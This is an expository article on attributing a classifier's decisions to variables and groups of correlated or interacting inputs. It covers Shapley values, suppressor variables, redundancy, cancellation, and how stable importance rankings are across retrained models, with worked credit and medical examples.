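# Attributing a classifier's decision to variables, groups of variables and members of a group when the inputs are coupled

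## What is being divided, and what makes variables coupled

A classifier is a program that uses measurements of a case to assign it to a class. It might classify a loan applicant as "will default" or "will repay", or a tissue sample as "malignant" or "benign". Each measured input is a variable. An attribution divides the evidence for a decision among the variables, or among groups of variables that belong together. This is easy when each variable contributes separately, but when variables overlap or act jointly, whoever produces the attribution has to choose among several defensible ways to divide the same total.

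### One refused applicant

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a population of loan applicants and trained a model, the sum of many small decision trees, to estimate each applicant's risk of default. They refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days past due, was using 53 percent of a $30,809 revolving credit limit, and had held their oldest account for 294 months. To explain the refusal, they compared this applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed and divided the difference in score among six groups of variables. They did this twice, choosing the 50 differently each time. Positive numbers count towards refusal.

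| Group of variables | Against randomly chosen near-passers | Against the most similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit (limit, balance, utilization) | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| File age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

In a case like this, we can ask how much each variable (utilization, say, or the number of late accounts) contributed to the decision, how much each group of variables contributed, and which members of a group account for its share.

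The table gives only the combined contribution of balance, limit and utilization, which is 1.14. Utilization is balance divided by limit, so changing one of the three while holding the others fixed produces a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov kept the three together for that reason. The applicant's balance was about twice the average of the similar near-passers, at a similar limit, which suggests that utilization is responsible. But that is an interpretation of the records, and nobody has yet divided the 1.14 among the three variables.

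The two columns differ even though the applicant and the model are the same. The random near-passers also averaged 53 percent utilization, so revolving credit could explain almost nothing, while only 54 percent of them had a late account. The similar near-passers all had a late account, and their utilization averaged 27 percent. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the difference was unusually large. But changing the comparison also changed which group of variables ranked first for 32 percent of refused applicants, so an attribution is incomplete unless it states the comparison used.

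### Evidence and its scales

The numbers in the table are in log-odds. If a class has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The evidence that an observation $e$ supplies for a class $h$ against an alternative $h'$ is $\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$, a quantity that statisticians call the weight of evidence. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

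$$\text{log-odds of } h \text{ against } h' \text{ after seeing } e \;=\; \text{log-odds before} \;+\; \text{evidence from } e$$

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who knows that a fever doubles a patient's odds of having the flu. The fever's evidence for flu is log 2, about 0.69, whether flu is common or rare that month.

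An example shows why log-odds are suited to division. Suppose a borrower has a 10 percent chance of default, and one finding raises it to 20 percent. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the finding adds log 2.25 = 0.81 to the log-odds. A second finding of the same strength, independent of the first among defaulters and among non-defaulters, multiplies the odds by 2.25 again, to 0.5625, and raises the probability to 36 percent. Each finding contributes 0.81 to the total log-odds change of 1.62, regardless of order, but in probability the first contributes 10 points and the second 16, although they are equally strong.

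Without that independence, the total evidence is still a sum, but the later finding's term has to be its evidence *given* the earlier one, so a finding's term can change with the order in which the findings are taken.

The choice of scale can also change which variable ranks highest. An increase from 98 to 99.99 percent adds two percentage points and 5.3 units of log-odds, while an increase from 50 to 60 percent adds ten points and 0.4 units. In SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a documentation page for a widely used attribution package, a toy score rises by 1 when variable A is above zero and by 100 when variable B is above 1.5. For a case with both variables at zero, A gets −0.5 and B gets −6.0 on the score scale. After conversion to probability, A gets −0.11 and B gets −0.03.

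Many classifiers produce a score for each class instead of a single probability. The evidence for one class over another is then the margin between their scores. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them, as is usual, this margin is exactly the log-odds between the two classes. With three or more classes, a single log-ratio can't represent all the evidence, so Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) use a vector of log-ratios in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*. It is simpler to name the rival class that the evidence is measured against. Evidence for flu against a cold, for example, is a different quantity from evidence for flu against everything else.

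### One decision, a whole dataset, and the world

Attribution concerns a decision or a class. Importance is how much a variable or group matters to a model's performance over a whole dataset, usually measured by how much worse the predictions get without it. The two can easily differ, because an average obscures the cases where a rare variable is decisive. In the loan simulation, the public-record variable contributed only 0.05 on average across refused applicants, but it was the largest contributor for 6 percent of them.

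It can also be unclear whether the numbers describe the model or the world that produced the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model, then calculated how much it contributed, which required filling in values for variables treated as unknown. When they drew these values without regard to the other variables (marginal replacement), body mass index got zero, which is correct if the goal is to describe what the model uses. When they drew values that fit the variables already known (conditional replacement), it got a positive share of the importance because it is correlated with variables that the model does use.

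Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the application, and they offer a test in support of each. On peer-to-peer loans, they reset each applicant's variables to the average, highest-ranked first. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from marginal replacement. This was almost guaranteed, because a variable's marginal attribution in a linear model equals its coefficient times its distance from the average. The second test is more informative. They simulated a drug response determined by 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking from conditional replacement recovered more of the 40.

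*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts these questions by what a score of zero would mean. It could mean that the model's output never changes with the variable, that the variable carries no information about the outcome, that the best achievable error is no higher without it, or that intervening on it does not change the outcome. The last meaning is causal, and attributions are often misread as causal effects. No figure in the loan table measures how paying off the balance would change the applicant's real risk of default.

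### Dependence and interaction

Variables are coupled when they show dependence, interaction or both. Dependence is a statistical relation among the inputs, such as correlation. Interaction means that the effect of one variable on the output changes with the value of another.

Dependence and interaction can each occur without the other. Two copies of the same late-payment flag are completely dependent, but a score that adds them has no interaction. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example of the reverse, in which the risk of default depends on whether two independent fair coin flips differ. One flip alone gives no information about the other flip or about default, but the two together determine the risk.

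Real variables tend to mix interaction and dependence. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, predicted house prices from variables including longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude were each of limited use alone but highly predictive together, because the pair fixes the location. Ocean proximity was useful alone but could be replaced by the coordinates, which already contain that information.

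Interaction always raises the variables' joint predictive power above the sum of their individual predictive powers. Dependence can raise or lower joint power relative to that sum, and when it lowers it, the two effects can cancel. König and colleagues construct an outcome $Y = X_1 + X_2 + cX_1X_2$ from two normally distributed variables with variance 1. In one version, $c = 0$ and the variables are uncorrelated, so they are not coupled. In the other, $c = \sqrt{6}$ and the correlation is 0.5, so the variables both interact and depend on each other. In both versions, each variable alone explains half the variance of $Y$ and the pair explains all of it, so measuring the predictive power of every subset of variables cannot distinguish the two versions.

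Whether variables interact also depends on the scale. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines interaction separately for the logarithm of the risk and for the log-odds. For example, the two findings above don't interact in log-odds, where each adds 0.81 regardless of the other. They do interact in probability, since each alone adds 10 percentage points and the two together add 26.

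### The Shapley value

If a variable's contribution depends on which others are already known, one response is to average over the possibilities. The Shapley value, from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on cooperative games, does this. Treat the variables as players who join one at a time, and let $v(S)$ be the evidence available once the set $S$ has joined, with $v$ of the empty set equal to zero. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds, over all orders in which the players can join. With two players there are only two orders:

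$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(1,2) - v(2)]$$

Suppose variable 1 alone supplies 0.8 units of evidence, variable 2 alone supplies 0.5, and the pair supplies 1.0 because they overlap. Variable 1 adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes last, so its value is the average, 0.65. Variable 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes last, so its value is 0.35, and the two values sum to the pair's 1.0.

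Shapley values always sum to the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out Shapley's result that his rule is the only one with this property that also treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and adds each player's shares when two games are added together. This uniqueness holds only once $v$ is fixed, which requires choosing what replaces a missing variable. The paper gives the example of a model that outputs $x_1x_2$, evaluated at (1, 1). If missing variables are set to 0, each variable gets ½. If they instead take their values from (1, 0), the first variable gets 0 and the second gets 1.

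This explains the oddest entry in the loan table, the +0.40 that a 24-year-old credit file contributed *towards* refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov had built an interaction into their simulated world: a file younger than about four years adds roughly $0.6 - 3.4u$ to the log-odds of default, where $u$ is utilization. For a near-passer with a young file and unused credit lines, swapping in the applicant's old file while utilization is still zero lowers the log-odds by 0.60. Swapping it in after utilization has changed to 53 percent raises them by 1.20, so the average over the two orders is +0.30. Over the 50 random near-passers, the same calculation gives +0.46 under the true risk formula and +0.40 under the trained model. The model had learned the designed interaction more or less correctly, but the result is not evidence of how file age affects default in real lending.

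Averaging has a price, which shows up when two equally placed variables jointly supply 1.2 units of evidence:

| Relation between the variables | Evidence from either alone | Added by either when it joins last | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exact copies | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Coin flips that matter only jointly | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The Shapley values are the same whether the two variables are copies or the coin flips, but either variable could be dropped without loss only if they are copies.

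A player can be a single variable or a group of variables. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes how to treat each group as one player, and how to keep individual players but have the members of each group join the coalition consecutively. The second method gives the Owen value.

### Post-hoc explanations and built-in decompositions

Three methods recur in this literature. SHAP computes or approximates Shapley values for the variables behind one prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model that is accurate near the original case. Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values across a dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. It therefore gives a variable's importance across the dataset, while SHAP and LIME give attributions for a single prediction.

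All three are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure examines an already trained model. A built-in decomposition instead takes the attribution from the same quantities that the classifier uses to decide. In a traditional credit scorecard, for example, the points for each characteristic add up to the score. The explanation then matches how the decision is made, but the variables can still be coupled. If a scorecard contains two copies of one variable, training can put all the weight on either copy or split it between them without changing any applicant's decision.

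Ge, Vellore and colleagues (2026) present a more elaborate built-in design in *Graph-Structured Hyperdimensional Computing for Data-Efficient and Explainable Process–Structure–Property Prediction*. They classify laser-fabricated silver structures by electrical resistance and report attributions at what they call the parameter, group and within-group levels. In machine learning, "parameter" normally means a weight that training adjusts, but Ge and colleagues use it for a measured input such as laser power or scan speed. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026) likewise lists flow rate and applied voltage as "process parameters". In engineering papers like these, a parameter-level attribution is an attribution to single variables.

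## How ranking variables one at a time goes wrong

Analysts usually rank variables by one of three measures: how much a variable's contribution to the score varies from case to case, how well the variable predicts the outcome on its own, or how much worse the predictions get when they remove the variable and retrain the model (leave-one-out importance). All three give the same order if the variables are independent and their effects add, but they can give three different orders if the variables are coupled. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, match such measures to purposes: a variable's predictive power on its own suits a search for a cheap substitute measurement, while leave-one-out importance suits a decision about whether to collect the variable at all. Neither measure shows what a group of variables contributes.

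One check that catches many of the problems is to subtract the sum of two variables' separate predictive powers from their predictive power together. A negative difference means that the variables overlap, and a positive one means that some of their predictive power is available only when they are used together. A difference of zero proves little, because interaction and dependence can offset each other exactly, as in the constructed example from König and colleagues.

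### Redundancy

Suppose a model's score is $x_1 + x_2 + 1.5\,x_3$. All three variables are standardized (mean 0, standard deviation 1), $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $x_3$ is independent of both. The contributions of the three variables have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 1.5, so $x_3$ ranks first.

But $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to be high together, so their contributions often add up rather than cancel. The variance of $x_1 + x_2$ is $1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8$, which gives a standard deviation of 1.95, so the pair moves the score more than $x_3$ does. At correlation $\rho$ the pair's variance is $2 + 2\rho$, which exceeds the 2.25 of $x_3$ whenever $\rho$ is above 0.125.

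The other two measures do no better. Here they are for the same score, treated as the outcome to predict:

| | Standard deviation of contribution | Variance explained alone | Variance lost on removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.00 | 3.61 | 0.19 |
| $x_2$ | 1.00 | 3.61 | 0.19 |
| $x_3$ | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 1.95 | 3.80 | 3.80 |

Ranking variables by how well each predicts on its own puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ on top but counts their shared information twice. Their separate figures add up to 7.22, while the pair's figure is 3.80. Leave-one-out barely counts the shared information, because either variable can stand in for the other. Removing one loses little predictive power, and the two losses add up to a tenth of the pair's 3.80. An analyst who discards every variable with a small leave-one-out loss would discard both, and with them the largest source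 of variation in the score. The warning sign is that the pair's figure is lower than the sum of the separate figures, with a difference of 3.80 − 7.22 = −3.42.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives formulas for how permutation importance and leave-one-out importance diverge in linear regression. Permutation importance depends only on a variable's coefficient and spread, so correlation has no direct effect on it, although shuffling a correlated variable causes separate errors. Leave-one-out importance shrinks almost linearly towards zero as the variables become more correlated. In simulations with 3 to 12 variables, the results matched the formulas closely for linear models and more loosely for random forests.

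Forests add another bias. A tree splits on one variable at a time, and whichever of two correlated variables it considers first seems to have the effect of both. According to Bladen and colleagues, forests therefore overstate the importance of correlated variables whose effects reinforce each other and understate the importance of those whose effects oppose each other. Bladen and colleagues also distinguish importance to a given model from importance to the prediction task, without favoring either. A redundant variable can be very important to the model and have almost no importance to the task.

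Redundancy also shows up in real data. König and colleagues predicted quality ratings for 6,496 wines from ten chemical measurements. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors alone, but it looked irrelevant by leave-one-out because it shared most of its predictive power with volatile acidity.

### Cancellation

If the score is instead $x_1 - x_2$ and the correlation is still 0.9, each contribution still has a standard deviation of 1. But the variance of the difference is $1 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.2$, so the pair's standard deviation is only 0.45. A case with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.8$ gets contributions of +2 and −1.8, which add up to only 0.2. If the score also contained $0.6\,x_3$, a ranking would put $x_3$ last, although it moves the score more than the other two combined.

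The sign that ranking variables one at a time has gone wrong is a pair of correlated variables whose contributions are large and opposite in case after case. The standard deviation of the summed contributions measures how much they cancel. Here it is 0.45, compared with 1.41 if the contributions were uncorrelated.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were exact copies, adding $100x_1 - 100x_2$ to the score would change no prediction but would put both variables at the top of the ranking. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem in additive models, which learn a separate curve for each variable and add up the results. People often choose these models because each curve is supposed to be readable by itself.

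One example from Siems and colleagues is a forecasting model with a daily and a weekly component. A flexible weekly component can also represent daily patterns, since a daily cycle repeats seven times a week. When they gave both components 400 terms, the model fitted the data well, but the components contained rapid oscillations that cancelled each other out.

They also found cancellation in the California house-price data, where the contributions of a district's population and its number of households largely offset each other. When they retrained the model with a penalty on correlation between contributions, both contributions were small, while the contribution of median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the rest, hardly changed. The penalty raised the average test error by about 10 percent, from 0.58 to 0.64. This increase is for the whole model, so it can't be attributed to this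 pair, but it suggests that some of the correlated contributions were useful.

Cancellation can be useful because the small difference between two variables may be what predicts the outcome. If the outcome is $x_1 - x_2$ in the example above, each variable alone explains 5 percent of the outcome's variance, and the two together explain all of it.

### Suppression

In an example with two equally common classes, variable $x_1$ has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while $x_2$ has a mean of 0 in both. Within each class, both variables are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The distribution of $x_2$ is the same in both classes, so $x_2$ alone carries no information about the class.

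It is still very useful. Think of $x_1$ as the class plus noise. Since $x_2$ is correlated with that noise, $0.8x_2$ is the best estimate of it, and subtracting the estimate leaves $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. This is the class plus leftover noise with variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. For a normal variable with means of ±1 and variance $v$, the log-odds are $2/v$ times its value, so

$$\text{log-odds} = \frac{2\,(x_1 - 0.8\,x_2)}{0.36} = 5.56\,x_1 - 4.44\,x_2$$

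With $x_1$ alone, the log-odds would be $2x_1$. The squared separation (the squared distance between the class means divided by the variance within a class) rises from 4 to $4/0.36 = 11.1$, and the error rate of the best possible classifier falls from 16 percent to 5 percent.

So $x_2$ is a suppressor with a large weight. If we add an independent variable $x_3$ that separates the classes exactly as well as $x_1$ does alone, its weight is 2 and its contribution has a standard deviation of 2.83. The suppressor's contribution has a standard deviation of 4.44, so $x_2$ ranks above $x_3$, even though $x_3$ alone could classify 84 percent of cases correctly. A suppressor can be identified by a large attribution combined with no relation to the class. The joint-minus-separate difference is also positive, at 11.1 − 4 = 7.1.

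Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Under these assumptions, each extra gram of carbohydrate lowers the log-odds of diabetes by 0.16 at a given reading, because breakfast explains part of the glucose. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. We know how breakfast affects blood glucose, so we wouldn't conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease. With less familiar variables, we could easily mistake the same numbers for evidence of a protective effect.

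Suppressors can have some relation to the outcome. In the wine data, König and colleagues found that residual sugar mattered mainly in combination with density. Sugar raises density, but the two have opposite effects on quality, which offset each other unless the model has both measurements.

### Which methods give credit to a suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out what popular methods do with a general version of this normal pair. They applied each method to the best possible classifier, so poor training can't explain the results.

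| Method | What it measures | Score for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Slope of the output as the variable changes | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Slope accumulated between a baseline and the case | Not zero |
| Partial dependence, SHAP with marginal replacement | Output averaged over unrelated values of the other variable | Not zero |
| SHAP with conditional replacement | Output averaged over values that fit the known variable | Not zero |
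| Permutation importance, pixel flipping | Extra error after shuffling or removing the variable | Not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the case that reverses the decision | Includes the suppressor |
| Shapley values of explained variance, models retrained for each subset | Average change in explained variance | Not zero |
| Shapley values of explained variance, one model | Weight times the variable's own correlation with the class | Zero |
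| Pattern | Covariance between the variable and the output | Zero |
| PatternAttribution | Weight times the variable's own class signal | Zero |
| M-plot, FIRM | How the average output differs across values of the variable | Zero |

The methods that give the suppressor zero all measure how it relates, by itself, to the output or the class. In the numerical example, the weight of −4.44 on $x_2$ makes its covariance with the log-odds zero ($5.56 \times 0.8 - 4.44 = 0$).

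Conditional replacement accounts for the correlation but doesn't solve the problem. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, marginal replacement assigns zero to the suppressor, $x_2$, because its value is average. Conditional replacement assigns it +0.42, because an average $x_2$ means that the noise in $x_1$ is probably small, so $x_1$ is more reliable. A counterfactual explanation would move the same case to $x_1 = 0.39$ and $x_2 = 0.49$, the nearest point on the decision boundary, but changing $x_2$ in the real world would not change the class.

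Wilming and colleagues add that looking only at the top-ranked variables does not solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative variable. That comparison depends partly on the units of measurement. In their two-variable problem, the standard deviation of the suppressor's contribution is always smaller than that of the informative variable's. But a suppressor can still outrank other informative variables, as in the example with $x_3$.

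### Whether the credit is a mistake

There is a good case for crediting the suppressor. The classifier's formula contains $x_2$, and deleting it would triple the error rate. For a case with $x_1 = 1$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1.5 moves the log-odds from 5.56 to −1.11 and reverses the decision. An attribution of zero would therefore misdescribe the classifier. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the credit is "true to the model." *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further, arguing that conditional replacement means inferring causation from correlation and that people should avoid it.

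Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reply that people don't read attributions this way, because they assume that a variable marked as important has something to do with the class. A radiologist may then dismiss a sound model because the explanation highlights tissue with no known link to cancer, or a researcher may pursue a variable that has no connection with the disease. The paper therefore proposes a formal requirement called the statistical association property, under which a variable can have a non-zero score only if it is statistically related to the outcome when taken alone. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already argued that a variable should have such a relation before it is called important. Most methods in the table fail the requirement. Built-in decompositions can fail it too, since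 even a simple linear model can give a non-zero weight to a variable that, taken alone, is unrelated to the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a variable. In their simplest example, $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $x_2$ is unrelated to it. The best model adds the two variables and recovers $y$ exactly. Its formula contains $x_2$, but its output is statistically independent of $x_2$, because for a given $y$, $x_1$ falls by one whenever $x_2$ rises by one. Similarly, a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be favoring one sex, or it may be removing a sex-related distortion from some other measurement. An auditor cannot tell which from the weight alone.

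I find this a strong argument about readers, but the proposed requirement has a cost.

In an example from König and colleagues, homework adds four points to a student's exam result and a review session adds two. Students who did the homework tend to skip the review session, so those who attend score the same on average as those who don't. A method with the statistical association property would therefore have to give the session zero, even though it helps every student who attends. Attendance looks just like the suppressor $x_2$ because it predicts nothing alone but improves the prediction when combined with another variable. We can tell a real but masked effect from a noise correction only if we know how the data arose.

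Martin and Haufe accept that one-variable measures miss too much, and they propose building causal knowledge into the calculation. Their version of the Shapley value treats the other variables as set by intervention rather than merely observed. Setting a patient's glucose level by hand would break its link with breakfast, so breakfast gets no credit. The method requires a causal diagram of the variables, and often nobody has one.

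Both sides can agree that, for a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the two variables together add 1.11 to the log-odds, however one interprets the separate contributions of +5.56 and −4.44. A report that gives this total and adds that $x_2$ corrects $x_1$ avoids the misreading without hiding what the classifier computes.

### Interaction

Two fair coin flips can matter only jointly, as in exclusive-or, where the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each flip alone gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, while the pair gives 1 bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin. The pair's information minus the sum of the separate amounts is +1 bit, the largest difference possible for a yes-or-no outcome.

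The relation doesn't have to be perfect. If the outcome has an 80 percent probability when the flips differ and 20 percent when they match, each flip alone still gives no information about the outcome, but the pair gives 0.28 bits and moves the log-odds to +1.39 or −1.39.

Any procedure that screens variables individually before training will discard both flips. Leave-one-out keeps them but gives each a full bit, so the scores add up to twice the information available. Checking all pairs helps, but it requires 4,950 checks for 100 variables and would still miss a pattern that appears only when three variables are considered together.

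Suppressors and exclusive-or variables can both score zero alone and matter in combination, but only exclusive-or variables interact in the log-odds. Flipping one exclusive-or variable reverses the effect of flipping the other. The suppressor changes the log-odds by −4.44 per unit whatever the value of $x_1$.

Comparing the variance a pair of variables explains jointly with the sum of what each explains separately can miss an interaction when the variables are redundant. König and colleagues construct an exam result that depends on whether a student did the homework *or* studied for ten hours, two habits that usually go together. Each habit alone explains 9 units of variance, and the pair explains 15. The difference of −3 is the sum of −6 from dependence and +3 from interaction, but the total alone suggests only redundancy.

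Yasenov and Adams-Cohen describe a case in which the confusion reaches a third variable. The outcome is the product of two independent variables, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise, and a proxy $Q$ is correlated with $Z$. If that correlation is 0.8, the measures come out as follows:

| | Alone | Lost on removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| $Q$ (proxy) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

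$Z$ and $W$ play identical roles in producing the outcome, but $W$ scores much higher because only $Z$ has a substitute, the proxy $Q$. $Q$ gets credit because it helps whenever $W$ is known and $Z$ is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say this credit is not an error, since the Shapley value is meant to share out overlapping information. However, $Q$'s score of 0.11 should not be read as a sign that the outcome depends on $Q$.

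### Noise variables that outrank the signals

Proxies can rank above the variables that produce the outcome. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated a numerical outcome equal to $X_1 + X_2$ plus random noise, and added three noise variables that play no part in producing it. They trained random forests on 1,000 cases and scored each variable by how much its splits reduced the prediction error. The two signals, $X_1$ and $X_2$, ranked highest when all five variables were independent and also when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. But when the correlation between the two signals was 0.5 and every other pair stayed at 0.8, all three noise variables outranked both signals.

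A noise variable is correlated with both signals, so its covariance with the outcome is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while a signal's is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The outcome has a standard deviation of 2, so the correlations are 0.80 and 0.75, and a search for the best single split in a tree will tend to select a noise variable.

The forest's ranking makes sense for prediction, because the three noise variables together account for 98.5 percent of the variance of $X_1 + X_2$. But it is misleading as a guide to what produces the outcome. Leave-one-out would in principle give the right order here, with zero for the noise variables, but the margin is tiny, because removing one signal lowers the explained share of the outcome's variance by only about 1 percentage point.

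Fröhlich and colleagues propose a remedy called local sample weighting. Before the forest evaluates a split on a variable, the method reweights the cases so that this variable becomes independent of the others. Suppose two yes-or-no variables agree in 80 percent of cases, and the outcome equals the first. The second variable then looks informative, because the outcome is "yes" in 80 percent of cases where that variable is "yes" and in 20 percent where it is "no." Each of the two agreeing combinations makes up 40 percent of the cases but would make up 25 percent under independence, so those cases get a weight of 0.625. Each disagreeing combination makes up 10 percent, so those cases get a weight of 2.5. After weighting, the outcome is "yes" 50 percent of the time for either value of the second variable, so that variable no longer looks informative.

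A test of the method used 100 variables, including two signals that were both strongly correlated with the same noise variable. The success score is 1 when every signal ranks above every noise variable. The ordinary forest scored 0.417, the result when one noise variable ranks first and the two signals rank second and third. With 5,000 cases, weighting raised the score to 0.999 for variables with three possible values and to 0.656 for continuous ones. Predictions on new data were about as accurate as without weighting.

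The method depends on the rare cases in which correlated variables disagree, so it needs a lot of data. With 500 cases, the score for three-valued variables stayed at 0.417. Weighting also doesn't help with exclusive-or, where each variable's average effect is zero even when the variables are independent.

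## Whether a ranking survives retraining

A ranking that describes one model correctly can change when another model is trained the same way. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) used gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They trained 50 such models, each with its own random seed, to tell malignant from benign breast tumors using 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They then ranked the measurements by their average absolute SHAP value. The order of "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, reversed at a rate of 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the order were random.

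In that experiment, 162 of the 435 pairs of variables had a reversal rate above 10 percent. Each seed also changed which cases the models trained on and which cases the SHAP values came from. When Caraker and colleagues held both fixed, 102 pairs still had a reversal rate above 10 percent.

### Why equally accurate models rely on different variables

Suppose an outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, where both variables are standardized and have a correlation of 0.98. The best model gives each variable a weight of 1. A model with weights of 1.3 and 0.7 makes predictions that differ from the best ones by $0.3(x_1 - x_2)$. This difference is tiny because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in most cases. Its variance is $0.09 \times 2(1 - 0.98) = 0.0036$, so the expected squared error is 1.0036 instead of 1. A model with weights of 0.7 and 1.3 has the same error but ranks the variables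 in the opposite order.

Moving weight $d$ from one variable to the other adds $2d^2(1-\rho)$ to the squared error. This approaches zero as the correlation $\rho$ approaches 1, so models that divide the weight differently fit the data almost equally well. With 1,000 cases, the difference between the two fitted weights has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.045 if the variables were uncorrelated, so which variable gets the larger weight depends largely on chance.

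Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. This is called the Rashomon effect, a term that *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) traces to the statistician Leo Breiman. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that researchers differ on the details, such as whether to measure error on the training data or on new data.

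The importance ranking from one model can be a poor guide to the ranking from a larger set of near-optimal models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the single best small tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On seven of the datasets, tau ranged from −0.22 to 0.71. Rankings based on the best 100 trees agreed much better with the ranking from all 10,000, with tau between 0.59 and 0.93.

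### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can have three properties at once if the models disagree about correlated variables. They define the properties as follows:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places variable $j$ above variable $k$ whenever the model's score for $j$ is higher.
- A ranking is *stable* if it does not depend on the model, so that one fixed order applies to every model in the class.
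- A ranking is *complete* if it places one variable above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem's one condition, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two variables $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model in the class scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher.

The proof uses one such pair, $j$ and $k$. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. By stability, this order holds for every model, including the one that scores $k$ higher. But faithfulness to that model requires $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. Placing $k$ above $j$ instead contradicts faithfulness to the other model.

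The argument is valid, but it doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to one model requires ranking $j$ above $k$, and faithfulness to the other requires ranking $k$ above $j$, so a fixed ranking can't be faithful to both, even if it is allowed to leave pairs undecided. Caraker and colleagues want to avoid this contradiction by allowing ties. That works only if "faithful" has the weaker meaning that the ranking never orders a pair in a way that contradicts the model. A ranking that ties every pair on which the models disagree is then faithful and stable, and lacks only completeness.

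### How much the premises assume

The impossibility follows mostly from the definition of stability, which requires one ranking to apply to every model. If the models disagree, no single ranking can match them all. Caraker and colleagues concede this in an appendix that compares their theorem with Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, where they write that requiring a constant ranking makes the result "trivially impossible".

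The Rashomon property also doesn't depend on how often models disagree, as long as some do. If 999 out of 1,000 retrained models rank income above age, the theorem applies just as it would if they split evenly, though most people would call the first case stable. A more practical requirement would be that two retrained models agree on a pair at least 95 percent of the time. The theorem doesn't rule that out, but whether a particular pair meets the requirement has to be measured.

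An even split follows only if the two variables are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data distribution unchanged and the training procedure treats them identically. Any fixed order of the two is then wrong for half of the models. Conditional replacement doesn't help here, because it treats the two variables symmetrically, just as marginal replacement does.

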